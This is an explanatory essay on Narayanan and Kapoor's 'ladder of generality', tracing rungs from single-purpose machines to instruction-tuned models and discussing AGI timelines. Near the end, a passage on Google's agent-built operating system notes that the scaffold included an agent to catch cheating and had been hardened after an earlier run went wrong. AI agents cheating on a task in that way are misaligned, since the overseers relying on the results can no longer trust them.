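# The Ladder of Generality: Narayanan and Kapoor's Picture of Progress toward AGI

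## What is the ladder of generality, and what is it meant to show?

The ladder of generality is a picture of the history of computing that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew in *AI Snake Oil*, a book for general readers published in September 2024. Each rung stands for a way of building or using computers that lets people get a machine to do a new task with less work than the rung below required. The ladder starts with machines that could do only one job and reaches, so far, AI models that follow requests in plain language. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is still some way off and that nobody can say when it will come. AGI here means a system that can do all or nearly all economically valuable tasks without anyone building it specially for each one.

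### The authors and the book

Narayanan is a professor at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer, was finishing a doctorate there when the book appeared, according to Princeton Engineering's *‘AI Snake Oil’*, an interview with the two. As VentureBeat tells the story, the project goes back to slides that Narayanan posted on Twitter in 2019, where he wrote that much of what companies were selling as AI "does not and cannot work". The slides went viral, and a newsletter and a book contract followed. (Since September 2025 the newsletter has had the name AI as Normal Technology, after an essay that matters a good deal below.)

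Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, mainly criticize predictive AI, the software that hospitals, insurers and courts buy to forecast what a particular person will do. The title can therefore mislead a reader who comes to the book for the ladder. Narayanan told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, that his complaint largely does not extend to generative AI, which produces text and images. He and Kapoor think the term "AI" covers too many things. They compare it to a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any form of transport, and people argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment when some mean bicycles and others mean trucks. So the ladder comes from two people who think chatbots are useful and expect them to improve.

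The ladder appears in chapter 5, "Is Advanced AI an Existential Threat?", and takes up about nine of the chapter's nearly thirty pages. It fills two sections, the second titled "What's Next on the Ladder?", between "What Do the Experts Think?" and "Accelerating Progress?". Narayanan and Kapoor therefore use it for a fairly narrow purpose, to show how far AI has come and how far it has to go, before they turn to the chapter's questions about danger. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where scholars recommend recent work, found the chapter's case against AGI catastrophe "inchoate" and pointed to their later essays for a richer version.

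### Some vocabulary

A *program* is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly. To write a program that translates French into English the traditional way, someone has to work out every rule, such as how to find the verb or what to do with an idiom, and write it down.

*Machine learning* replaces the rules with examples. The programmer collects *training data*, in this case a large number of French sentences paired with good English translations, and runs a learning procedure on it. The procedure starts with a mathematical formula that contains many adjustable numbers. It applies the formula to an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps over and over. The formula with its final numbers is a *model*, and it can translate sentences that were not in the training data, although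 nobody has written a rule of French grammar into it.

A *language model* is a model that has learned from text, usually by predicting the next word. To predict the next word well across millions of web pages and books, it has to learn grammar, many facts and some patterns of argument, so it can do tasks for which nobody trained it separately. Developers call this a *pretrained model* because the general training comes before any adaptation to a particular use. Further training, called *instruction tuning*, gets the model to follow requests in plain language, so a person who wants French translated into English can now type a sentence asking for it.

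### The picture and the view it opposes

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the AI newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed the book in October 2024. His friendly review, *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, quotes the sentence from chapter 5 on which Narayanan and Kapoor base their picture of progress: "We don't think AI can be separated into 'general' and 'not general.'" They go on to say that the record shows "a gradual increase in generality".

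On this view, "general" is a relative term, like "tall". A programmable computer of the 1950s was very general compared with a machine that could only tabulate census returns, but very narrow compared with GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Anyone asking whether a system is general therefore has to specify a comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor still consider the term AGI meaningful, and they use it for something higher on the ladder.

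Some critics come close to treating AGI as a meaningless term. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that it is a vague signifier that lets technology companies raise billions and avoid accountability. They point out that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. This position is more radical than the ladder, because if AGI means nothing in particular, there is no point in asking how many rungs away it is.

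Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder is aimed mainly at people who expect AGI soon. OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Google's DeepMind have both aimed to build it from the start. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in a widely read essay that the leading laboratories would have AGI before the end of the decade, and that it would give a decisive economic and military advantage to whichever country got there first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI" and expects it to speed up science dramatically. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank stood beside the US president and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon".

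This outlook mixes two beliefs: that AGI is a threshold, and that the laboratories will cross it within years. The threshold matters so much to believers because of what might follow. As Lee explains the reasoning, once a model is as good as a human AI researcher, a laboratory can run thousands of copies and have them develop still better models.

Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the idea of a threshold by describing progress as a long run of gradual steps, and they challenge the short timetable by arguing that the steps still to come are unknown. Someone could accept the first argument and reject the second, since gradual progress can also be fast. They could agree that no clear line separates general systems from narrow ones and still expect, within a few years, a system that does nearly everything people are paid for.

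### Two conclusions to test

The first conclusion is that nobody can say when researchers will reach the next rung or AGI. Researchers produce thousands of innovations, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that they do not know whether any will lead to the next step. "Nor do we know how many more steps on the ladder there are," they add, in the passage that Understanding AI quotes.

They make a related admission in the classroom exercises on AI as Normal Technology's *AI Snake Oil* page. One exercise concerns Moravec's paradox, the old observation that chess, which people find hard, comes easily to computers, while seeing and walking, which people find easy, do not. The authors suspect that the paradox is a just-so story. They also say that they "aren't optimistic about finding any criterion" for telling in advance which unsolved tasks will turn out easy for AI. If nobody can say which tasks will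 fall next, it is hard to see how anyone could date the day when the last of them falls. (Hard, but perhaps not impossible. Insurers cannot say who will die next year and are quite good at saying how many.)

The second conclusion is that AGI is a "serious long-term possibility", but "we're not very high up on the ladder yet". Lee quotes both phrases as fragments within his own sentences, leaving out any reasons or hedges that surrounded them in the chapter. The missing context matters because much of the conclusion depends on the second phrase.

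The two conclusions need different kinds of support. The first needs only evidence that people have been bad at foreseeing rungs. The second is an estimate of height, which requires some idea of where the top is, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they lack that. If the number of remaining steps is unknown, it could be twenty or one. A reader commenting on Lee's review objected that nobody can rule out the possibility that highly capable AI is about one more breakthrough away. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the weaknesses of present systems are visible from any rung, and that a long list of weaknesses suggests a long climb. That may well be right, but it is an argument from the state of AI in a given year, not from the history of the rungs.

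For the same reason, better systems could make the second conclusion false without affecting the first. "Yet" refers to 2024, when GPT-4 and its rivals were the state of the art.

### The ladder after 2024

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research center at Columbia University, published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, whose very large effects arrive over decades because firms, workers and laws have to change before anyone can make full use of it.

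In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define the ladder more exactly: "We conceptualize progress in AI methods as a ladder of generality." Methods are the general techniques that raise what AI can do, as distinct from applications, the products that people build with them. At each higher step, a new task takes less programmer effort, so the same effort covers more tasks. They think this effort has fallen toward zero for some applications, such as translation programs, which large language models have made "relatively trivial" to develop. They deny that this has happened where mistakes have serious consequences and the task is hard to simulate, as with driving. They say it is tempting to extend the trend until a system does everything "out of the box" with no programmer effort, which is one common idea of AGI.

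Narayanan and Kapoor also give their own version of the first conclusion. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, one of the founding events of AI research, had newly gained programmable machines and hoped for significant progress from a "2-month, 10-man" effort. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people today often say AGI needs only one more thing, such as larger models, generalist agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) or a way of learning from few examples. They reply that "what appears to be a single step might not be so". Learning from few examples could require many separate advances, each useful for certain kinds of task.

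The ladder matters less to the essay's argument than to the book's. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say their case for slow effects on society would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast, since the delays come from building products and getting people to use them. A reader can therefore reject everything they say about rungs and still accept the essay's main thesis. Likewise, slow effects on the economy would not be evidence that the methods are low on the ladder. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published on AI as Normal Technology, they repeated that they do not expect capabilities to "hit a wall". They also extended their doubts about dates for AGI, recalling their earlier argument that people might not know whether someone had built it even after the fact.

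The paperback of *AI Snake Oil* came out in the same month. Narayanan and Kapoor list a new preface and a new epilogue on the AI as Normal Technology page *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, but mention no change to chapter 5.

In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasized other ideas. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) is the edited transcript of a keynote Narayanan gave that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. None of the three arguments he announces at the start concerns the ladder. He defends the 2025 framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that improve themselves. He also objects to the habit of treating self-improvement, AGI and superintelligence as links in one chain. He says they are separate dimensions of progress, and that AGI itself has two senses, humanlike thinking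 and the capacity to do economically valuable work. He compares this to sailing to Hawaii, where one name for the whole group of islands is good enough far out at sea, but the crew needs a name for each island as the ship gets closer.

The comparison to a ship approaching a group of islands fits the ladder a little awkwardly, because a ladder leads in one direction and the ship has several places to land. The ship is also getting closer, which doesn't quite match the tone of "not very high up".

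In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani founded STABL, a non-profit laboratory, to study what holds back AI's effects on society. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sets out four theses for the laboratory, which concern AI's potential to transform society, the slow pace of human and organizational change, the need to reform institutions, and defenses against AI's risks. None of the theses is about the ladder's rungs or the distance to AGI. The founders write that they expect capabilities "to continue improving quickly".

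## What are the rungs, and what work did each one remove?

The floor of Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder in *AI Snake Oil*, which they number zero, is special-purpose hardware. The six rungs above it are, from lowest to highest, programmable computers, stored-program computers, machine learning, deep learning, pretrained models and instruction-tuned models. The names and order are theirs, but matching each rung to a machine and a year takes some judgement, because most of these ideas existed on paper or in a laboratory well before anyone could make much use of them.

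In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that each step "rests on the ones below it". They hedge their main claim in the caption to their ladder drawing, where they say that higher rungs need less programmer effort "for some tasks". This allows for tasks where the effort stays the same or grows.

An ordinary office job makes it easier to see where the effort goes. Suppose a mail-order company gets 10,000 written complaints a month and wants to sort them into ten topics, such as billing, late delivery and faulty goods. A clerk needs about a minute to read a letter and choose a topic, so a month's letters take about 167 hours, or four weeks of one clerk's time. (That is an illustrative guess, like every other estimate for this company. Only the rough proportions matter.)

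### Machines for one job

In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee uses census tabulation as his example of a single-task machine's work. For the 1890 US census, the engineer Herman Hollerith supplied machines that counted punched cards. Clerks punched one card per person from the census forms, and the position of each hole stood for an answer, such as sex or place of birth. An operator put the card into a press and pulled down a set of spring-loaded pins. Wherever the card had a hole, a pin went through it into a small cup of mercury, closing an electric circuit that moved a dial forward by one.

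This removed the tallying but none of the reading. Clerks had needed most of a decade to finish the 1880 count by hand. Because the wiring determined what the machine could do, anyone who wanted a different calculation had to rewire it or build another machine.

At the complaints company, clerks would still spend four weeks a month reading letters and punching a topic onto each card. The machine would save them perhaps two days of adding up. If nobody sold a suitable machine, an engineer might need a year to design and build one.

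Hollerith's tabulators were a little above the bottom of the ladder. Operators could change which combinations of answers the machine counted, and within a few years railroads were using the same equipment to tally freight. The tide predictor that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed in the 1870s is a purer example of a single-purpose machine. Its wheels and pulleys could only calculate the tides for a port.

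### From cables to stored programs

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape by following a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape carries a description of the other machine's rules. A person who wants a new calculation can therefore write new symbols instead of changing the hardware. Turing was working on a problem in logic, and engineers took about a decade to build electronic machines with anything like this flexibility.

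One of the first was ENIAC, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945 to calculate artillery tables for the US Army. Its operators prepared it for a new problem by plugging in cables and setting switches. Planning a setup could take weeks and putting it in place could take days, but this was much quicker than building a new machine. At the complaints company, perhaps two weeks of preparation would replace the year of engineering, and the clerks would read and punch as before.

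A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Engineers at the University of Manchester ran the first program on such a machine in June 1948. The program had 17 instructions and took 52 minutes to find the largest factor of a number. The engineers could give the machine another job by changing the contents of its memory, without rewiring it.

Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes treat these two rungs as one. In a passage that Understanding AI quotes, they say the general-purpose computer ended the need "to build a new physical device every time", and that people now only have to write software. That describes the Manchester machine well, but not really ENIAC, which people programmed by connecting cables by hand.

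Storing instructions as data also allowed one program to produce another. Early programmers wrote in binary code, which was tedious and error-prone. From the 1950s, they could use compilers to translate more readable languages, such as Fortran or COBOL, into binary. Compilers removed an enormous amount of programmer effort, so they look like a rung by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, but the list doesn't include them. Lee discusses them in a different argument, about how long programmers have been automating their own work.

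Once complaints arrive as typed text, a stored program can do some of the reading. A programmer writes rules such as "if the letter contains 'overcharged', file it under billing". Writing and testing a decent set takes perhaps two weeks. If the rules can place four letters in five, a clerk has 2,000 left to read each month, which takes a bit less than a week. Letters like "You charged me twice for a lamp that arrived broken" are harder, because each such case needs another rule that somebody has to think of first.

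### Learning from examples

Machine learning removes the work of writing rules. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote one of the earliest programs to do this, which played checkers. It scored a position by adding up several measures, such as the advantage in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. It then looked some moves ahead, compared its first score with the score of the positions it found there, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. Samuel reported in 1959 that the program could learn to play better than he did after eight or ten hours of play, though he had supplied the measures himself.

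The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957 and 1958, is simple enough to work through by hand. To use it on complaints, make a list of words and give each word a number *x*, which is 1 if the word occurs in the letter and 0 if it doesn't. The perceptron has a weight *w* for each word and one extra number, *b*. It computes

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

and files the letter under billing if *s* is greater than zero. All the weights start at zero. When the perceptron misses a billing letter, the procedure adds 1 to *b* and to the weight of every word in the letter. When it wrongly accepts some other letter, the procedure subtracts 1 from each of them.

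The first letter, "refund not received", is a billing complaint. Its sum is 0, so the perceptron misses it, and the procedure adds 1 to "refund", "not", "received" and *b*. The second letter, "parcel not received", is a delivery complaint, but its sum is 3, so the perceptron wrongly labels it as billing. The procedure then subtracts 1 from "parcel", "not", "received" and *b*, which leaves "refund" at 1, "parcel" at −1 and everything else at 0. After these two corrections, the perceptron sorts both letters correctly without anyone specifying which words matter.

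Samuel and Rosenblatt both relied on the rungs below. Samuel's program ran on IBM's early stored-program computers, and Rosenblatt first tried out the perceptron as a program on another such computer. A programmer still had to write the learning procedure, but could then reuse it with new examples.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that with machine learning, people only have to collect training examples. In their book, as Understanding AI quotes it, they say people also have to "devise a learning algorithm suited to that data". I think the book's account is more historically accurate.

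In practice, much of that devising meant choosing features, the measurable properties of an example that the procedure works with. Samuel's checkers measures were one set of features, and the perceptron's word list is another.

At the complaints company, a clerk labels 5,000 old letters by topic in about two weeks. A programmer spends another week deciding which words and phrases to count, and the training itself takes minutes. The total is three weeks, one more than writing the rules took. The approach saves time later, when the company adds an eleventh topic, because the clerk can label a few hundred more letters in a day and nobody has to untangle the old rules.

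### The long neglect of neural networks

By this point, the order of the list no longer matches the order of events. Samuel's and Rosenblatt's programs appeared within about a decade of the first stored-program computer. The perceptron is also a simple neural network, a system of connected units loosely modelled on brain cells, so the ancestor of deep learning is as old as machine learning. The idea goes back further, to a mathematical model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, before ENIAC existed. In their book, Narayanan and Kapoor trace generative AI to innovations "dating back eighty years" in the title of one section, and call the next section "Failure and Revival".

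The failure had a mathematical side. Suppose the company wants to detect letters about missing parcels. "The parcel never arrived" is one, and so is "The parcel failed to arrive". "Your parcels have never failed to arrive" is not, and nor is a letter with neither word. If only "never" and "failed" carry information, a perceptron needs weights that satisfy four conditions:

- with neither word, *b* ≤ 0
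- with "never" alone, *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- with "failed" alone, *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- with both, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is zero or negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must also be greater than zero. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training will help. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a series of such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and interest in neural networks fell.

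An extra layer of units solves the problem, because one of its units can detect "never" and "failed" together and count against the topic. Researchers then need a way to train the layers between input and output. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. *AI milestones*, a set of lecture slides, lists an earlier layered network, Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, which recognized visual patterns. It also lists Yann LeCun's LeNet of 1989, which used backpropagation to learn to read handwritten digits. Banks were using LeNet's descendants to read checks in the 1990s, but most machine learning researchers moved on to other methods.

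Learning of any kind had long been a minority interest in AI. According to Deep Learning with Python's *What is deep learning*, most AI textbooks didn't mention learning until the 1980s, and for a long time most experts expected to reach human-level AI by writing enough rules by hand. One famous attempt was Cyc, which *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts as the first major effort to teach a machine common sense explicitly.

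In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor blame the long neglect on herding, the habit among AI researchers of crowding around popular ideas, though they also mention inadequate hardware. The Hedgehog Review's *Lessons of Babel* (2025) emphasizes the lack of data and computing power, which the internet and graphics processing units (GPUs, chips made for video games) eventually supplied. If herding was the obstacle, researchers could have reached deep learning years earlier. LeNet is some evidence against this, because a sound method was available in 1989 but the data and computing power it needed were still missing for most problems.

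### Deep learning

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. The layers near the input learn to respond to simple patterns, such as edges in a photograph, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects. This rung removed the work of designing features by hand, because the network learns them during training.

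The turning point came in 2012, at a yearly contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs assembled by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues. Programs had to recognize 1,000 kinds of object after training on about 1.2 million labelled pictures. An error meant that none of a program's five guesses for a picture was right. A network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, now usually called AlexNet, had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up, which used features that people had designed. *Hardware Accelerators for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts its timeline of the past decade's AI with AlexNet.

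Very little in AlexNet was new in principle. Its layers resembled LeNet's, and it was trained with backpropagation. Training took five or six days on two gaming GPUs. Labeling the training images had taken far more human effort. Li's team had paid tens of thousands of people over the internet to check what was in them.

This tradeoff was well worth making for images, since nobody had found a good way to describe a dog to a computer. It was less attractive for text, where counting words already works fairly well. In 2015, Xiang Zhang, Junbo Zhao and Yann LeCun compared networks that read text one character at a time with older methods based on counts of words and phrases. The older methods remained strong on datasets of up to several hundred thousand examples, and the networks began to do better only with millions of examples.

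On this rung, the effort goes up for the complaints company's particular task. An engineer could choose a network in a week and train it in a day, but a clerk would need about eight years to label a million letters, and the company would need about as long to receive them, so a sensible manager in 2015 would have stayed with the word counts.

### Pretrained models

Researchers got around the shortage of labels with self-supervised learning, which trains a model on unlabeled text. A word in a sentence is hidden and the model is trained to predict it, so the hidden word serves as the label. Since this pretraining covers the general patterns of language, a particular job needs only a little further training, or *fine-tuning*.

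According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), researchers first used pretraining to give a network stable starting values, and in the early deep learning years they usually trained each model from scratch. For text, this changed in 2018, when Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder showed that a pretrained model with 100 labelled examples could match a model trained from scratch on 100 times as many. That June, OpenAI published GPT, which predicts the next word, and in October Google published BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Both used the transformer, a 2017 network design well suited to training on very large amounts of text.

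This rung saves the complaints company more work than any before it. The company needs 500 letters instead of the million it needed on the previous rung. A clerk labels them in a day, an engineer spends two days on fine-tuning and testing, and the computer runs for about an hour. Pretraining still requires a large dataset, but one laboratory can now collect it once for everybody.

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 made even fine-tuning optional. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, compared with about 340 million in the larger version of BERT. OpenAI was confident in size partly because of scaling laws, which are regularities in how models improve with more data and computing power. A user could put a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new case, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern correctly. This happens without any change to the model's parameters,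 as *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) points out, so any learning lasts only as long as the prompt.

GPT-3's results were impressive but uneven. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. On one of the tests, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance. Prompting made it much easier to get a usable system, but in 2020 it seldom gave the best results.

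The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022) compared earlier neural networks to special-purpose computers and GPT to a general-purpose computer that runs programs in natural language. On his analogy, machine learning repeated the climb from Hollerith to Turing, but somebody still had to write the program. At the complaints company, an employee with no training in machine learning could build a rough sorter in an afternoon by pasting a dozen sorted letters above each new one. They would still have to find by trial and error which dozen letters and which layout gave good answers.

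### Instruction tuning

GPT-3 could fail to answer a request because it continued text, and the text after a request is not always an answer. In OpenAI's example, a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it replied with more requests of the same kind, as if it were completing a list of exercises.

OpenAI's remedy, published in 2022 as InstructGPT, had three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly.

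Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the contractors weren't just favoring their own style. The raters were judging whether an answer did what the user had asked, which GPT-3 was often poor at despite everything it had learned, so their preference doesn't show that the small model knew more. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's pretraining had needed. Nearly all of InstructGPT's ability came from pretraining, which makes it a good example of one rung resting on another.

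Now the manager of the complaints company can spend ten minutes typing a sentence that names the ten topics and asks for each letter's topic. Checking 200 of the answers takes more than three hours, so most of the remaining work is checking. The manager also has to decide which topic fits the letter about the broken lamp that was billed twice, a question unresolved since the clerks punched cards. Narayanan and Kapoor remark in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that saying unambiguously what one wants is "a surprisingly big part of the overall effort" when people outsource software, and they expect such work to grow.

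Much labour also moved out of the user's sight. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes pretraining as computationally intensive and fine-tuning as labour-intensive. According to Deep Learning with Python's *Future of AI*, over 25,000 people work full time on training data for language models, reviewing failures and suggesting better answers. The Stanford research group Hazy Research (2023) thought the advances from human feedback and instruction training looked "downright classical", because they brought back the human-supplied examples that self-supervised learning had seemed to make unnecessary.

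Something similar happens inside firms that use the models, where, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), the complexity behind an easy interface moves to specialists such as prompt engineers and the people who manage data. The same is true of older software, where a web programmer can ignore machine code because other people have taken care of it. So a rung does remove work for the person with a new task, but across the industry much of that work has become a large upfront expense that developers spread over millions of users.

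### Lower rungs in use

Narayanan and Kapoor's list ends with instruction tuning, and whether later reasoning models and agents belong above it is a separate question. No new rung has completely replaced the ones below it. In their teaching notes for the book, Narayanan and Kapoor say that in 2024 social media platforms still mostly used purpose-built models to detect hate speech and incitement, a task much like sorting complaints. General-purpose models appealed more to smaller platforms.

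The likely reason is volume. A small platform spends most of its money on getting a system to work at all, so easy setup matters a lot. A very large one can spread the cost of labelling and engineering over billions of posts, and cares more about the price and accuracy of each decision. The Bullshit Machines, an online course about language models, advises that a tightly scoped model will probably do better than a general one on any specific task. This accuracy argument weakens as general models improve, but a small classifier can still be far cheaper to run.

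The hardware has moved in the opposite direction from the ladder, becoming less general. AlexNet used consumer GPUs, whereas the largest recent models, according to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, run on "AI accelerators", chips specialized for operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers gave up some generality in the chip to make enormous training runs affordable, and those runs produced the most general software anyone has built.

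## What makes one rung higher than another, and is there a top?

Narayanan and Kapoor rank the rungs by how much human work each one saves. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define a higher rung as one that requires less programmer effort for a new task and allows more tasks for a given amount of effort. A little notation (not theirs) helps show how the two parts of this definition fit together and what they leave out.

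Write *E*(*t*, *r*) for the hours of human work it takes to get a computer to do task *t* with the methods of rung *r*. If those methods can't do the task at all, *E* is infinite. For a budget of *b* hours, write *S*(*b*, *r*) for the set of all tasks with *E*(*t*, *r*) ≤ *b*. Rung *r*′ is then higher than rung *r* if

- *E*(*t*, *r*′) ≤ *E*(*t*, *r*) for every task *t*, and
- *S*(*b*, *r*′) contains everything in *S*(*b*, *r*), for every budget *b*,

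with a real saving on at least one task.

These two conditions are equivalent. If no task gets harder, every task that fitted the budget before still fits, so the set can't lose members. Conversely, suppose the set loses no members at any budget. If the budget is exactly the effort a task took on the lower rung, that task is in the lower rung's set. It must then be in the higher rung's set too, so it takes no more effort there. A programmer with one job to do will care about *E*, and a firm with a fixed number of programmers will care about *S*.

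### "For some tasks"

The definition of a higher rung has to cover every task, but Narayanan and Kapoor write only "for some tasks" in their caption. If effort falls for some tasks and rises for others, neither rung is higher.

In an example with invented figures, a programmer can write a payroll program in 100 hours but could never write rules good enough to spot dogs in photographs. With deep learning, the dog-spotter takes 300 hours. A network that learned to calculate wages from old payslips might take 2,000 hours, and it would still pay some people the wrong amount. Within 300 hours, hand-written programs cover only payroll and deep learning covers only dog-spotting, so neither approach covers everything the other does. Mathematicians call this kind of arrangement a partial order, meaning that some pairs may have no ranking. The real history contains such pairs, since deep learning made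 recognizing objects in photographs much easier but sorting one company's complaints much harder.

There is an obvious repair. Nobody has to throw away the old methods when new ones arrive, so a person on rung *r* can use whichever rung up to *r* is cheapest:

*E**(*t*, *r*) = the smallest of *E*(*t*, 0), *E*(*t*, 1), …, *E*(*t*, *r*)

This quantity can never rise as people add rungs, so the ladder is in order again. But this fix makes the order nearly automatic, because any new technique that helps with a single task now counts as a step up, even if all it does is recognize dogs better. To say that pretraining was a bigger step in *generality* than a better dog recognizer, somebody has to count the tasks that now take less effort. That count depends on how the tasks are listed, since sorting letters into ten topics could be one task or ten. It also depends on how much effort is available.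 The latest rungs look like a much bigger improvement to someone with a free afternoon than to a company that can give fifty engineers two years.

### Reliability, and work done upstream

The definition also doesn't specify how well the computer has to do the task. Adding a required success rate *q* gives *E*(*t*, *q*, *r*), the work it takes to get the task done correctly at least that often. This matters most for tasks with many steps. Suppose an AI system books a business trip in twenty steps, gets each step right 95% of the time, and makes its errors independently. It will complete about 36% of trips without a mistake. At 99% per step, it will complete about 82%. To get 99% of trips right, it can make only about one error in 2,000 steps. An afternoon of prompting might be enough to reach 95% per step, but it is much less clear what it would take to reach one error in 2,000.

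So two rungs can change places as *q* rises. A plain-language request may get a model to read the totals off invoices within ten minutes, correctly nineteen times in twenty. A written program for one fixed invoice form might take two weeks and then almost never fail. Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem the capability-reliability gap, but they treat it as an obstacle to building products and leave it out of the definition. If *q* were included, they would probably say that the recent rungs have cut effort dramatically where a modest success rate is enough, and much less where errors have serious consequences. Narayanan doesn't think people will always have to write code for the unusual cases. He told the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, that systems can learn to handle them, though often only by doing real tasks inside real organizations.

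The other missing term is the work that moves upstream, to whoever trains the model. Call it *U*(*r*) and suppose that *n* tasks share it. The total human work per task is then

*E*(*t*, *q*, *r*) + *U*(*r*) / *n*

The top rungs are higher only if many people want many things done. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 25,000 people each spend 1,800 hours preparing a model's training data, or 45 million hours in total. Spread over a billion new tasks, that is less than three minutes per task. If there were only 10,000 tasks, it would be 4,500 hours per task, and people would do better to keep writing programs by hand.

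Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that they defined the ladder by "programmer (or user) effort", and that a user doesn't care how hard the laboratory worked. But leaving out *U* affects what the top would look like, because *E* could fall almost to nothing while *U* remained enormous. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) defines its highest level by the upstream term, *U*, and requires a system that, given a possibly vague goal, develops itself further with no human involvement. A model that did everything its users asked but needed a laboratory of thousands to produce its successor would be at the top of the ladder and still fail this test.

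Even the user's effort can be hard to see. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92 in usage fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that, by Google's own account, the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. The agents also worked inside a scaffold, the layer of code, prompts and tools around a model that lets it act on a task. This scaffold gave agents specialized roles, including one to catch cheating, and Google had strengthened it against cheating after an earlier run went wrong. Google didn't report how many attempts the prompt took, or whether anyone restarted stuck agents by hand, so nobody outside the company can estimate *E* for this task to within a factor of ten. *E* may still be a small fraction of the effort the job used to take. Kapoor, Narayanan and their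 colleagues also agree that the run adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

### Methods and products

The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing the book and the later essays for Jotwell, took the ladder to be a metaphor for the slow, society-wide work of innovation and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor put it under invention, which they define as producing new methods. They use "innovation" for turning methods into products and "diffusion" for the spread of those products through society. The climb has to be slow if it involves firms, habits and laws, as Ohm's reading implies, but if the ladder belongs to invention, methods could climb it quickly while most offices carried on as before.

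The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor once compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as who will commit a crime or file an insurance claim. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical techniques and a few hand-picked features, and none used the transformers behind language models. This is good evidence that adoption is slow, but it doesn't show which rung the methods of the day had reached.

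Still, Ohm's mistake is easy to make, because Narayanan and Kapoor measure methods by the effort of building applications. *E* is the total effort a particular job takes, and a better method reduces only part of it. Their example is the software that chooses posts for social media feeds. The models inside it have become increasingly general, yet the whole system can still contain around a million lines of other code, for things like business rules and the user interface. If most of *E* goes into hand-written code, a large improvement in the method may barely reduce the total.

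### Scales that measure the system

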